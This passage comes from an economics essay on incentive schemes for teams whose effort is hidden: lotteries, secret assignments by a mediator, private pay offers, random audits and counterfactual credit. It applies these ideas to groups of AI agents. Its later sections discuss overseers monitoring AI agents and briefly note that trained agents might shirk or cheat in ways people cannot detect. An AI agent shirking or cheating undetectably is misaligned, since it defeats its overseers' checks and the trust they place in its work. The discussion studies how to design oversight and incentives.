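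The lottery is also as open to renegotiation as Holmström's threat of no pay, because before drawing the lots, all three members would rather cancel it and take 66.7 each. Rasmusen proposes drawing the lots before anyone can renegotiate. Once the scapegoat is known, the other members gain from the contract and will block any change. After a massacre only one member gains, so that member must have a veto. If time passes between the work and the result, the team can hold the draw in between. A member who has worked then has nothing to fear from the lottery, provided the others have worked too, so any objection suggests guilt. Rasmusen adds that a lottery needs no budget breaker, who might be tempted to make the team fail.

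A person with discretion over the punishment may still refuse to carry it out. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, study a principal who sees only whether the team met its target. The principal will blame a member only if that member was really responsible for a failure. At most one member can be responsible, and the principal cannot tell which, so a team with joint responsibility escapes blame. Its members foresee this and contribute nothing. The principal can solve this by naming one responsible member in advance, as long as nobody else can be blamed. That member then has a reason to start work and ask the others for help, which they give because they dislike refusing a colleague.

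Li and Schnedler note that most subjects in a large field experiment by Cappelen and colleagues (2018) likewise preferred sparing the guilty to punishing the innocent. A principal with this preference would not carry out a massacre, or even punish a scapegoat. Random punishment therefore needs an enforcer without discretion, such as a court bound by the contract or a program that makes the payments automatically.

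### A partner who occasionally rests

Risk-neutral members need another approach. Legros and Matthews (1993) showed in *Efficient and Nearly-Efficient Partnerships* that a large class of partnerships can come as close as they like to efficiency while sharing out all their output. The partners deliberately give up a little efficiency so that the output sometimes proves who shirked. Legros (1989) had already worked out this approach for two partners in *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships*.

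Each partner either works, at a cost of 1, or rests. In one version of the example, output is 2.5 if both work, 1 if one works and 0 if neither does, so the partnership's gain after costs is highest, at 0.5, when both work. To make both work every time, each partner's share would have to fall by at least 1 when output falls from 2.5 to 1. The two cuts would total at least 2, but output falls by only 1.5.

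Now let partner B rest with a small probability ε, while A always works. The partners agree on the following shares, shown for ε = 0.01.

| Output | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0 | −49.75 | 49.75 |

B loses exactly 1 by resting and saves exactly 1 in effort, so it is indifferent and willing to randomise. A would lose only 0.5 by resting if B were sure to work, which is too little. But if A rests on an occasion when B is also resting, output is zero. B cannot bring that about alone, so a zero proves that A shirked, and A pays. Let D be the drop in A's share when output falls from 1 to 0. A works if

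(1 − ε) · 0.5 + ε · D ≥ 1, that is, if D ≥ (1 + ε)/(2ε).

This threat must grow as the partnership gets closer to efficiency. At ε = 0.1, A must be ready to pay 4.75 and the partnership's net gain is 0.45. At ε = 0.01 the figures are 49.75 and 0.495, and at ε = 0.001 they are about 500 and 0.4995. As with the principal's rare bonuses, no value of ε is best, because the gain keeps rising as ε falls towards 0, but at ε = 0 nothing can prove that A shirked.

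The method also works with continuous effort, the case that Holmström's theorem covers. Take the earlier partnership in which output is the sum of the efforts and an effort of a costs a²/2. With two partners, the efficient effort of 1 each gives a net gain of 1, and an equal split gives 0.75. Legros has both partners randomise, one of them occasionally making no effort and the other occasionally making an effort of 2. It is enough for one to do so:

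- A always makes an effort of 1. B does the same, except that with probability ε it makes none.
- If output y is at least 1, B receives 0.5 + (y − 1)²/2 and A receives the rest. B's share then rises exactly as fast as its cost of effort, so B is indifferent.
- If output is below 1, A must have shirked, because A's effort alone would have produced 1. A pays B a fine.

Without the fine, A would halve its effort and gain 0.25. With ε = 0.01, a fine of about 25 prevents this, and the partnership's net gain is 0.995. Holmström's theorem therefore rules out full efficiency in this partnership but allows outcomes arbitrarily close to it.

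Nobody pays the fine if the partners follow the plan, and only a partner who has shirked can be fined, so in that respect the scheme is fairer than Rasmusen's lotteries. But it works only if A can pay the fine. Legros considers letting A risk ruin instead, but observes that a partner who might rest by mistake would never sign such a contract. The plan is also sensitive to B's beliefs about A. In the work-or-rest example with ε = 0.01, B collects 49.75 if both rest, so if B suspects that A rests even once in a thousand times, B would do better to rest every time.

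Some partnerships can avoid these fines because their output shows who has worked. If output in the work-or-rest example were 1 when A rested and 1.1 when B rested, each partner could be made to pay for its own shirking, and both would work every time. Legros and Matthews found that almost all deterministic partnerships with finitely many actions can reach full efficiency. So can partnerships whose output is limited by whichever member contributes least. In these, at efficient effort, the amounts each member would save by slackening slightly add up to the output lost, so the pay cuts needed to deter slackening add up to exactly that loss. Miller (1997), in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, proved that a deterministic partnership can also reach full efficiency with limited liability if one partner can see and report what at least one other does.

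### A secret principal

The scheme of Legros and Matthews doesn't work when the only results are success and failure and luck affects which occurs, because a failure then never proves that anyone rested. Suppose the team of three that decides by majority, with the usual subtasks and an effort cost of 1, receives 15 to divide after a success and nothing after a failure. The third member's work adds 0.134 to the chance of success, which is worth 2.01 to the team, so all three should work. But for all three to work every time, each would have to be paid 1 / 0.134 = 7.45 more for a success than for a failure. That comes to 22.3 in total, and the team has only 15 to share. Letting members rest occasionally doesn't allow a fixed rule to get close to full effort either, because the required payments hardly change when everyone almost always works.

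Rahman and Obara (2010), in *Mediated Partnerships*, give the job of drawing secret assignments to a mediator, a neutral party or machine that brings no money of its own. Their construction appears in full in an earlier working paper, *Secret Contracts for Efficient Partnerships* (Obara and Rahman, 2006), under the name "secret principal":

1. With probability 1 − ε, the mediator tells everyone to work.
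2. Otherwise it picks one member at random and secretly tells that member to rest, while telling the others to work.
3. If one member had the instruction to rest and the project succeeds, that member pays an amount k to each of the others.
4. In every other case nobody pays anything.

Let P(m) be the chance of success when m members work. Ignoring any share in the output itself, a member with an instruction to work obeys if

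(ε(n − 1)/n) · [P(n − 1) − P(n − 2)] · k ≥ c.

The first factor is the probability that somebody else is resting, which is the only case in which effort earns k. A large enough k always satisfies the condition. A member told to rest has no incentive to work, because working takes effort and makes the payment to the others more likely. The resting member pays the others for success, as a principal would, and the team can make ε as small as it likes.

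In the majority team, the members can also share the 15 equally whenever all three have instructions to work. This provides part of the incentive, and the shares on success when someone is resting can be set to provide the rest. The next table gives the results of several arrangements. Net value is the team's expected output minus its costs of effort.

| Arrangement | Chance that all three work | Net value |
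|---|---|---|
| Two work and one openly rests, equal shares | 0 | 10.64 |
| Each works with probability 0.94, independently, equal shares | 0.82 | 11.37 |
| Secret assignments, equal shares | 0.83 | 11.49 |
| Secret assignments, resting member gets nothing | 0.89 | 11.55 |
| Secret assignments, resting member pays 34 on success | 0.97 | 11.63 |
| Secret assignments, resting member pays 465 on success | 0.997 | 11.65 |
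| All three work every time | 1 | 11.66 |

The team can get nearly nine tenths of the possible improvement on 10.64 without any member ever paying money in. In that arrangement, each member rests with probability 0.035, and when one rests, the other two get 7.5 each if the team succeeds. Heavy payments add only the remaining tenth or so. The size of the penalties, the usual complaint about these schemes, therefore matters much less in this team than the limiting case suggests.

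Obara and Rahman proved that when members do have to pay in, only their total liability affects what the team can achieve. Legros and Matsushima (1991), in *Efficiency in partnerships*, had found the same for partnerships with random output. It doesn't matter who has the money, because a rich member can give a poor one a fixed sum in advance, which the poor one then stands to lose. The fixed sum doesn't change anyone's incentives, since it doesn't depend on the result.

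The member who pays here has done exactly what the mediator asked, unlike Rasmusen's scapegoat. Each member is equally likely to be chosen, so payments and receipts balance on average, but a member told to rest with 34 at stake expects to lose about 29. The team must therefore bind its members before the instructions go out. The resting member would also be better off if the project failed. In the model, members can only work or rest, but a real member might find a way to damage the project. Rasmusen saw the same danger in Holmström's outsider.

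As in the principal's schemes, the instructions must stay secret, so no member can draw them. Where no neutral party is available, cryptography may be able to replace it. *Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria* gives two protocols in which a blockchain program draws the instructions and shows each participant only its own.

### Clearing the innocent

Rahman and Obara also asked which teams can use such a scheme. They concluded that "profitable deviations must be attributable", which means that when someone disobeys, the team must be able to show statistically that some member is innocent, even if it cannot find the culprit.

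In the working paper's version of the condition, each member i has a habit of disobedience, meaning a probability λᵢ(b | aᵢ) of taking action b after an instruction to take aᵢ. If the mediator has drawn plan a, this habit lowers the probability of a publicly observed result s by

Σ λᵢ(b | aᵢ) · [Pr(s | a) − Pr(s | b, a₋ᵢ)],

where the sum runs over i's possible actions b, and a₋ᵢ is what the others do. The condition fails if every member has some habit of disobedience for which this change is the same for all members, in every plan and for every result. Anyone could then have been responsible, and a team that must balance its budget cannot punish everyone at once. Obara and Rahman proved that the condition is exactly what a team needs to get arbitrarily close to any pattern of effort, whatever its members' preferences, using secret payments that add up to zero.

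The majority team satisfies this condition. If all members are told to work, any of them could have caused a shortage of successes. But if C is told to rest, disobedience by A or B can only make success rarer, and disobedience by C can only make it more common. C therefore can't be the cause of a shortage of successes under that plan, and can safely be the one who pays A and B for success.

Obara and Rahman's other main example is a pair that fails the condition. Friday can work or shirk, and Robinson can monitor him, at a cost, or not. A public signal shows correctly whether Friday worked if Robinson monitors, and is a coin toss if he doesn't. Suppose the mediator has told Robinson to monitor, and the signal matches Friday's instructions only half the time. Robinson may have failed to monitor, or Friday may be disobeying half of his instructions. Both produce the same pattern, so the mediator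 can't clear either man. As a result, no scheme in which the two only pay each other can bring them close to the efficient outcome, in which Friday works and Robinson hardly ever monitors.

With outside money, Robinson can be induced to monitor Friday even if only Robinson sees the signal. The mediator sometimes tells Friday to shirk, without telling Robinson, and pays Robinson only when his report matches Friday's instruction. Suppose Friday is told to work nine times in ten, monitoring costs Robinson 1, and he earns 1.11 for correctly reporting work and 10 for correctly reporting shirking. He then expects to earn 2 if he monitors and 1 if he always reports work without looking, so the extra pay just covers the cost of monitoring. But Obara and Rahman acknowledge that the two would gain by colluding, because if Friday tells Robinson his instruction, Robinson can give the right report without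 looking.

### Fixed credit among AI agents

A group of AI agents faces a fixed sum when subsystems from several vendors split one fee, when agents compete for shares of a set computing budget, or when a training method scores each agent against the group's average, so that the scores always add up to the same total. An overseer who trains agents on absolute scores can act as its own budget breaker, because the reward is only a number and the overseer can raise or lower it for every agent at once. Where the total is fixed, random punishment is a poor choice for agents trained to maximise their expected reward, because such training gives them no reason to avoid risk. The schemes of Legros and Matthews and of Rahman and Obara suit them better, since both were designed for risk-neutral members. Limits on how far a score can fall would then restrict punishments as limited wealth does. The example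 of the majority team suggests that this need not be a serious handicap, as long as an agent told to rest can receive nothing while the others share its credit.

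## Secret pay as a guard against everyone shirking

A contract can have good and bad equilibria, and most results about profit assume that the agents end up in a good one. Ezra and colleagues, for example, judge a contract for complements by its most productive equilibrium. They find it by starting with every agent taking every available action, then letting agents drop whatever is not worth the effort until nobody wants to change. The same procedure leads to the least productive equilibrium if it starts with nobody working. The principal cannot rule out that real agents will start there.

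A more cautious principal wants a contract under which everyone working is the only equilibrium, which economists call unique implementation. Keeping agents uncertain about each other's pay saves this principal money. Dütting and colleagues proved that secret assignments under fixed payments gain nothing when agents' efforts are complements and each agent either works or rests, but their result compares the best equilibrium under each contract and does not require ruling out the bad ones.

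### How complements get stuck

In the earlier two-agent project that no fixed contract could make profitable, the chance of success is 0, 0.4 or 1 when neither, one or both agents work, and work costs each agent 0.4. If a success is instead worth 3, the usual payment of 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.667 to each agent makes both working an equilibrium and leaves a profit of 1.667.

But if one agent rests, working adds only 0.4 × 0.667 = 0.27 to the other's expected pay, which is less than the cost of effort. So both resting is also an equilibrium, and it earns the principal nothing. With a payment of 0.667, an agent will work only if it is certain that the other will. At 0.7 it must think this at least 86 per cent likely, and at 0.8 at least 50 per cent. The payment has to reach 1 before an agent will work whatever it expects the other to do.

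### Unequal pay for identical agents

In *Incentives and Discrimination*, Winter (2004) found the cheapest fixed, public contract for which the only equilibrium is that every agent works. Let P(m) be the chance of success when m of n identical agents work.

- Some agent must be willing to work even if all the others rest, or nobody working would be an equilibrium. This agent needs c / (P(1) − P(0)).
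- A second agent must be willing to work if only the first does, or the team could get stuck with one worker. It needs c / (P(2) − P(1)).
- The chain continues to the last agent, who can count on all the others and needs only the ordinary payment, c / (P(n) − P(n − 1)).

Payments slightly above these amounts are enough to make every agent work. When efforts are complements, an agent's work is worth at least as much when agents later in the chain work as when they shirk, so the agent does better by working whatever they do.

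In the two-agent project, the chain pays one agent 0.4 / 0.4 = 1 and the other 0.667, for a total of 1.667, and profit falls to 1.333. The agents are identical and do the same work, but one earns 50% more than the other. Winter proved that the cheapest contract pays every agent a different amount exactly when each additional worker adds more than the one before.

The differences in pay can be large. In one of Winter's examples, a project needs three tasks, each of which is certain to succeed if its agent works and has a 50% chance otherwise. Effort costs 1. The chain pays 8, 4 and 2 on success, whereas a principal who trusted the agents to reach the good equilibrium would pay 2 to each. If the agents' costs are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, the payments hardly change, but the agent with the lowest cost must now come first, and it earns about four times as much as the agent with the highest cost.

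The chain insures against both agents resting. In the two-agent project it reduces profit by a fifth, so it is worth using if both agents would otherwise rest more than 20 per cent of the time. They may be less likely to rest if they can talk to each other, since at 0.667 each gains 0.27 if both switch from resting to working. Winter showed that the ordinary payments are enough if the agents can agree to work. Yuan (2026), in *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting*, objects that this assumes a strongly cooperative culture.

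### Why substitutes need no chain

When agents' efforts are substitutes, a payment high enough to make an agent work when all the others work is also high enough when some of them rest, so guarantees over all equilibria were easy to obtain. In the two-agent OR project, an agent promised 13.55 gains ten times the cost of effort by working if the other rests. Halac (2024) writes in *Contracting for Coordination* that planning for the worst equilibrium "has no bite" for substitutes.

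Some other teams are also safe from everyone shirking. Winter's condition for equal pay is that the last agent to join adds no more than any earlier one. The majority vote among three agents meets this condition because the third worker adds exactly as much as the first and less than the second. The ordinary payment of 7.45 therefore makes each agent work regardless of what the other two do.

### Uncertainty about rank

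In Winter's chain, the agents can see each other's contracts. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2021), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, let the principal make private offers instead. The principal announces how it will draw the payments, then tells each agent only its own payment. Before it works, an agent knows what it will receive for a success, as under a fixed contract, but it doesn't know its place in the chain. The principal doesn't tell any agent to rest, unlike in the schemes with secret assignments.

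A simple version for the two-agent project offers A either 1 or 0.667, with equal probability, and offers B 0.8. (All payments are in fact slightly higher, to break ties.)

- If A's offer is 1, A works whatever B does.
- B cannot see A's offer but knows that it is 1 half the time. Even if A rests the other half, B's work adds ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.5 on average, so 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 is enough to make B work.
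- Since B is sure to work, A works for 0.667 as well.

The payments now total 1.633 on average, compared with 1.667 for the public chain. The saving comes from B's uncertainty about whether A is certain to work, just as uncertainty produced the saving when the principal kept the choice of helper secret in the four-agent project. If B knew, it would need to be paid 0.833 on average.

The best scheme makes both agents uncertain:

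1. The principal draws a number k from 0 to m − 1, each equally likely.
2. It tosses a coin to choose a leader, who gets the number k + 1. The other agent, the follower, gets k + 2.
3. It tells each agent its own number and payment, but not which of them is the leader.
4. An agent with the number 1 is promised 1 on success, an agent with m + 1 is promised 0.667, and an agent with any other number is promised 0.8.

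An agent with number 1 must be the leader, and it works whatever the other does. An agent with number 2 is equally likely to be the leader or the follower. If it is the follower, the other agent has number 1 and works. If it is the leader, the other has number 3 and may rest. Its work therefore adds at least 0.5 on average, and 0.8 is enough. Because agents with number 2 are sure to work, the same argument applies to number 3, and so on to m + 1. This rules out every pattern in which anyone rests, including the one where both do.

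The payments total 1.6 + 0.067/m on average. The case m = 1 is the public chain with a random leader. The total is 1.633 for m = 2 and 1.607 for m = 10. As m grows, it approaches 1.6, or 0.8 per agent, and profit approaches 1.4. The principal can't quite reach that profit, because the argument that rules out everyone shirking starts from an occasional offer of 1.

Halac and colleagues give a general formula that confirms these figures. Each agent's payment is its cost of effort divided by its average contribution, where the average is over the places it might have in the chain and only the agents before it work. If n agents are identical and every place is equally likely, the contributions in the average add up to P(n) − P(0), and each agent's payment is

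n · c / (P(n) − P(0)).

For the two-agent project, this is 2 × 0.4 / 1 = 0.8. In Winter's three-task example, it is 3 / (1 − 0.125) = 3.43 each, for a total of 10.3, compared with 14 for the public chain.

### Secrecy and equal pay

Halac and colleagues proved that the best private scheme pays identical agents the same, except on rare occasions such as when an agent's number is 1. Unequal pay is strictly worse for the principal. An agent that is pessimistic about the others' effort needs a high payment, which falls quickly as the agent becomes more optimistic. An optimistic agent needs little more if its optimism drops slightly. The principal therefore does best to make identical agents equally uncertain.

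In this model, the cheapest contract discriminates between identical workers only if pay has to be public. Halac and colleagues conclude that either rules requiring public pay could make discrimination worse, or firms that discriminate have other reasons for doing so. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (2023) finds that identical agents also get identical rewards when the payoffs themselves are uncertain, even though full coordination must be the only equilibrium.

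Uncertainty stops being useful to the principal when the agents' effort costs differ enough, because the principal would rather assure the high-cost agent that the low-cost one will work. Under Halac and colleagues' condition, this happens in the two-agent project when one agent's effort costs at least 2.25 times as much as the other's.

Secrecy saves more when the workers' efforts complement each other more strongly. If the first and second workers add d₁ and d₂ to the chance of success, uncertainty about rank removes a fraction (d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁) of the extra cost of ruling out the bad equilibrium. This fraction is only 0.2 in the project above, but it is 0.82 in the AND project with the usual subtasks, where the first worker adds 0.074 and the second adds 0.746. The expected wage bill in the AND project is 2.2 if the principal trusts the workers to reach the good equilibrium, 12.3 under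 the public chain and 4.0 in the limit with uncertain ranks.

### What can go wrong with private offers

The scheme fails if agents can prove to each other what they have been offered. Suppose two agents show each other their offers, and each has been promised 0.8. If one rests, working adds only 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the other's expected pay, so both resting is an equilibrium again. Halac and colleagues show that when agents can disclose their offers before working, there is an equilibrium in which they all do so and the principal does no better than with public contracts. They suggest this may help explain why many employers forbid staff to discuss pay.

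A leak does less harm here than in a scheme that pays only agents who work alone, where it can remove both agents' reason to work. Two agents who have each been promised 0.8 would still both gain by working, so that equilibrium remains possible, although the leak brings back the risk that both shirk.

The agents must also trust the principal to draw the payments as announced. All the reassurance comes from the rare offer of 1, and the principal would save money by secretly leaving it out. Halac and colleagues assume that the principal can commit to the announced draw. Buffa, Liu and White study a team whose members see only their own contracts and therefore worry about how strong the others' incentives are. They find that the principal can gain by appointing a team leader who sets all the bonuses and therefore sees them. This reassures the leader and raises effort, though the leader takes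 too much of the money.

A long chain of numbers also requires agents to reason through many steps. An agent with the number 11 works because it expects agents with the number 10 to work, and they work because they expect the same of agents with the number 9, and so on down to 1. In the two-agent project there is little reason to make the chain this long, since m = 2 already achieves half of the possible saving.

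### Payments that depend on the other agent's offer

The principal can save more if an agent's payment can depend on what the other agent was offered. In a scheme from Halac and colleagues, each agent independently gets the label 1 with a small probability γ and the label 2 otherwise. An agent labelled 1 receives 1 on success and works whatever the other agent does. An agent labelled 2 receives 0.667/γ on success if the other's label is 1, and nothing if it is 2. It earns money only when the other is certain to work, and in that case its own work adds 0.6 to the probability of success. Its expected gain from working is γ × 0.6 × 0.667/γ = 0.4, just enough to cover its cost of effort.

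As γ shrinks, the average payment to each agent approaches 0.667, so ruling out the bad equilibrium costs the principal almost nothing. The table compares this scheme with the others for the two-agent project, including one that sometimes secretly tells one agent to rest and pays only agents who work alone. The last three rows give limits that the principal can approach but not reach.

| Scheme | Expected total pay | Profit | Is the intended behaviour the only equilibrium? |
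|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 0.667 each | 1.333 | 1.667 | No |
| Public chain, 1 and 0.667 | 1.667 | 1.333 | Yes |
| Uncertain rank, 0.8 each | 1.6 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Pay depends on the other's label | 1.333 | 1.667 | Yes |
| Pay only for working alone | 0.8 | 2.2 | Yes |

Paying only lone workers earns the principal the most because it doesn't require both agents to work every time. Both this scheme and the one with labels need very large bonuses. If bonuses are capped at 3, the value of a success, the simple versions earn about 1.5 each. Keeping agents uncertain about their rank earns nearly as much, 1.4, without promising any agent more than 1.

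Halac and colleagues say the scheme with labels may be unrealistic because agents have to work without knowing what they will be paid for a success. Yuan raises the same objection and adds that laws requiring pay transparency are spreading.

### Ways to do without secrecy

Yuan instead lets agents show publicly that they intend to work. In the two-agent project, A first chooses between two contracts. On success, "collaborate" pays each agent 0.7, while "monopolise" pays A 1.72 and B nothing. If A chooses "monopolise" and works alone, it expects 0.4 × 1.72 − 0.4 = 0.288. Choosing "collaborate" and then resting would earn A at most 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so A would never do that. When B sees A choose "collaborate", B can therefore infer that A means to work, and B works too. A foresees this and chooses "collaborate", because it expects to earn 0.3 when both work.

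The total payment is 1.4, and the principal can bring it as close to 1.333 as it likes, with equal pay and no secrets. The result depends on B drawing the right inference from A's choice. Yuan acknowledges that a bad equilibrium remains, in which A monopolises because it expects both agents to rest if it collaborates. The principal then earns only 0.4 × (3 − 1.72) = 0.51.

*Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams* (Park and Song, 2025) adds a bonus for reporting a colleague who rests, which the principal pays only if the project succeeds. An agent who expects the others to rest then prefers to work and monitor them. This deters everyone from resting, so no one monitors, and the principal pays no more for full effort than in the ordinary good equilibrium.

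Payments can be lower still when agents can see each other's work. Winter found that they fall when agents act in turn. Suppose B moves second in the two-agent project and can see whether A worked. A payment of 0.667 makes B work if A did, but not otherwise. A's effort then raises the chance of success from 0 to 1, so a payment of 0.4 is enough to make A work. The total is 1.067, compared with 1.333 under the public contract, which pays each agent 0.667.

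Randomness can also help when agents check each other. Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2024), in *Managing Information Production in Teams*, study agents who gather information for a series of decisions and need incentives both to do the work and to report honestly. Without randomness, the best design arranges the agents in a chain of peer monitoring. Efficient monitoring conflicts with spreading the agents over different tasks, and randomising tasks and payments eases this conflict.

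The principal can also observe more than the joint result. In *Monitoring Teams*, Halac, Kremer and Winter (2024) let the principal divide a team into groups and see whether each group has completed all its tasks. If the principal could choose the equilibrium, the expected wage bill in their model would be the same for any grouping. When work has to be the only equilibrium, smaller groups lower the wage bill because each agent's pay depends on fewer others. The next table uses their formula, and the one for uncertain ranks, to give the expected wage bill for an AND project with four agents, the usual subtasks and a total effort cost of 4.

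| What the principal sees | Public chain | Uncertain rank (limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the whole team's result | 1,273 | 16.0 |
| The results of two pairs | 24.7 | 8.1 |
| Each subtask | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Secrecy about rank saves more than dividing the team into pairs, but the figure of 16 is hard to approach. The principal must still occasionally promise an agent about 1,670 on success, which pairing does not require, and needs a very long chain of numbers to make that offer rare enough.

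Halac, Kremer and Winter also proved that the groups should be as equal in size as possible. A group of three and a single agent would cost 127 under the public chain, about five times as much as two pairs. When agents' costs differ, each group should combine low-cost and high-cost agents, so that the low-cost agents can reassure the others. As evidence, they cite a study by Adhvaryu and colleagues of a large Indian garment maker that paid bonuses for team performance. The firm tended not to put its best managers with its best workers, although doing so would have raised revenue. A survey of the managers suggested that the firm wanted every team to meet a minimum standard.

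## The case for measuring each contribution instead

Every scheme discussed so far assumes that the principal cannot see effort. That was reasonable for men loading trucks, but the designer of a group of AI subsystems can often log each step, rerun the task, or remove one subsystem and see what changes. A principal who can find out what each agent did can reward each one for it, which removes the team problem. On this view, an overseer of software need not have the problem that randomised contracts are meant to solve.

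Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that designers might not need to monitor AI agents, because they could choose reward functions that give the agents no reason to shirk. But they also point out that nobody can be sure what a trained system is optimising, and that AI agents may find ways to cheat that people cannot detect. A cautious overseer would still check, so the value and cost of each check matter.

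### The informativeness principle

Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, worked out when imperfect information improves on a contract that depends on the result alone. Economists call his answer the informativeness principle: a signal should affect pay if it carries information about effort beyond what the result already reveals. For an agent who works or rests, let x be the result and y the signal. The signal is useless if the ratio

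Pr(x, y | rest) / Pr(x, y | work)

depends only on x. If it also varies with y, the principal can learn something about effort from y.

The usual explanation of the principle is that agents who dislike risk want compensation when luck affects their pay, and better information leaves less to luck. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of oil executives, whose firms all profit when the oil price rises, however good the executives are. The principle therefore favours comparing each firm with its rivals. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström added that competition has no value beyond the information it provides. Two AI subsystems that answer the same query are worth comparing, because the comparison removes the effect of the query's difficulty. A contest between subsystems with unrelated queries would only add noise.

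Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring has no value when the agent is risk-neutral. Under limited liability, it can still help because better information reduces the surplus the principal has to leave the agent. As with secret assignments, the minimum expected pay is c / (1 − L), but L is now the lowest ratio over all combinations of result and signal, so adding a signal reduces expected pay only if it lowers L.

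This is a problem for overseers who read the logs only after something has gone wrong. In the OR project, if one agent rests while the other works, success is 0.926 times as likely as when both work, but failure is ten times as likely. A failure is therefore already strong evidence against the agent, and checking the logs afterwards saves money only if a resting agent passes the check less than about one eleventh as often as a working one. A much weaker check would save money if used after successes. This difference arises because the principal can withhold a bonus from an agent that fails the check but cannot fine it.

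### Random audits

Suppose the principal checks each agent with probability q, each check costs k, and a check always shows whether the agent worked. The principal pays c/q to an agent it finds working and nothing otherwise. An agent who works expects q · c/q = c, which just covers its effort, and an agent who rests gets nothing. Each agent costs the principal

c + qk.

In the OR project with v = 348, profit before checking costs is therefore the first best, 343.2. Suppose each check costs 10, ten times as much as the effort, and the principal checks each agent a tenth of the time. The principal pays 10 to each agent it finds working, spends an average of 2 on checks, and earns 341.2. It would earn 318.3 with the best fixed contract, which would be better only if each check cost more than about 124.

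Secret assignments are a closer competitor, since their profit can approach 342.7. But they also rely on a kind of audit, in which the principal assigns one agent to rest in order to test the other. Each test lowers expected project value by 25.7 and saves 1 in effort, for a net cost of 24.7. The test is also imperfect, because the project can succeed even if both agents rest. A perfect direct check used at the same frequency is therefore better if it costs less than 24.7.

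When inspections are rare, paying a bonus for passing can cost the principal less than withholding payment for failing. In one scheme from *Contract Design Beyond Hidden-Actions* (2024), the agent keeps its usual payment for success unless an inspection shows that it departed from the agreed action. With q = 0.1 in the OR project, that payment would have to be 6.04, and each agent would expect to receive 5.99. Under the audit contract above, each expects only 1. The difference arises because an agent that cannot be fined has little to lose from a rare inspection, while the principal can make the bonus for passing as large as it can afford.

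Each agent's audit bonus depends only on its own effort, so the agent will work regardless of what it expects the others to do. This removes the risk that everyone shirks. In the AND project, the public chain that ruled out shirking had an expected wage bill of 12.3 for two agents, compared with 2 plus the cost of checks under the audit bonus.

The principal may be tempted to skip the checks, though, because once the agents have worked, a check costs k and obliges the principal to pay a bonus. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) describes a remedy from Jost (1991), in which the principal either inspects or pays the cost of the inspection to the agent. The principal then saves nothing by skipping the check, but in the present model each agent would cost c + k instead of c + qk. A program that randomly selects the audits and pays the bonuses automatically would be cheaper.

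### Imperfect checks

Real checks make mistakes. Let t be the probability that a working agent passes and s the probability that a resting agent does. A bonus b for passing makes the agent work if q · b · (t − s) ≥ c. Its expected pay is then q · b · t = c · t / (t − s), which is again

c / (1 − L), with L = s/t.

The ratio L is the false-pass rate divided by the true-pass rate. Expected pay does not depend on q. The principal can often do better by paying only when the agent passes the check and the project succeeds. If the check's errors are unrelated to the project's result, L is multiplied by the corresponding ratio for project success. The table applies this to the OR project when a working agent passes 95 per cent of the time, and shows profits before checking costs.

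| A resting agent passes | L for the check | Expected pay, bonus for a pass | Expected pay, bonus for a pass and a success | Profit in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 0.05 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 343.1 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 1.27 | 1.24 | 342.7 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 2.11 | 1.95 | 341.3 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 19.00 | 8.12 | 328.9 |

Even the check in the last row, which barely distinguishes work from rest, cuts each agent's expected pay from 13.44 to 8.12 when the principal combines it with the result. An overseer with a mediocre check should therefore use it if it is cheap and its mistakes are not concentrated in the runs where an answer produced without effort happens to succeed.

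### Measuring what an agent added

An audit requires a way to tell work from rest. For language models that distinction is often unclear, so researchers usually measure how much difference an agent made. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) trace this idea to the difference rewards of Wolpert and Tumer (2001), which compare the joint reward with what the team would have earned if one agent had taken a fixed default action. In 2018 Foerster and colleagues instead compared an agent's action with the average of its possible actions. They used a critic, a model trained to predict rewards, because physical systems are hard to rewind.

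In its simplest form, a difference reward is

Dᵢ = R − R₋ᵢ,

where R is the joint result and R₋ᵢ is the result without agent i. This looks like a direct measurement of the marginal contribution, but its value to the principal depends on how it obtains R₋ᵢ. Suppose the principal reruns the OR project without agent i, and luck plays out afresh. The outcome of the rerun doesn't depend on whether i worked the first time, so by the informativeness principle it is no use for paying i. If the principal pays only when the real run succeeds and the rerun fails, expected pay is still 13.44. If the rerun reproduces everyone's luck exactly, however, a success that turns into a failure without i proves that i worked, and expected pay falls to 1.

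A trainer can use negative rewards, so limited liability is less of an obstacle. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, prove that subtracting R₋ᵢ leaves the average training update unchanged, as long as R₋ᵢ doesn't depend on what agent i did in the real run. The subtraction can make the updates less noisy. In this form, individual credit helps an agent learn faster from the joint reward but does not change its incentive.

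The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a more thorough measure. It averages an agent's marginal contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [f(S∪i) − f(S)],

where the sum runs over all teams S without i. The shares add up to the team's whole gain over doing nothing, which difference rewards generally do not. In both the OR and the AND project, two workers raise the chance of success by 0.82, so each has a Shapley value of 0.41. Their average difference rewards, by contrast, add up to only 0.15 in the OR project and to 1.49 in the AND project.

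No single number measures an agent's worth for every purpose. In the OR project with v = 348, the second worker has a Shapley value of 143, but hiring it adds only 25.7. Judged by removal, each worker looks nearly redundant, but a principal who dismissed both would lose 285. Shapley values also require more computation, since ten agents form 1,024 possible teams, while removing agents one at a time takes only eleven runs.

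### Replaying one message

Chen and colleagues' method, C3, measures the value of an individual message. It goes back to the point where an agent wrote the message, samples alternatives from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team finish the task several times from each. The message's credit is its average final reward minus the average for the alternatives. Unlike a rerun without the agent, this gives the principal new information about what the agent wrote.

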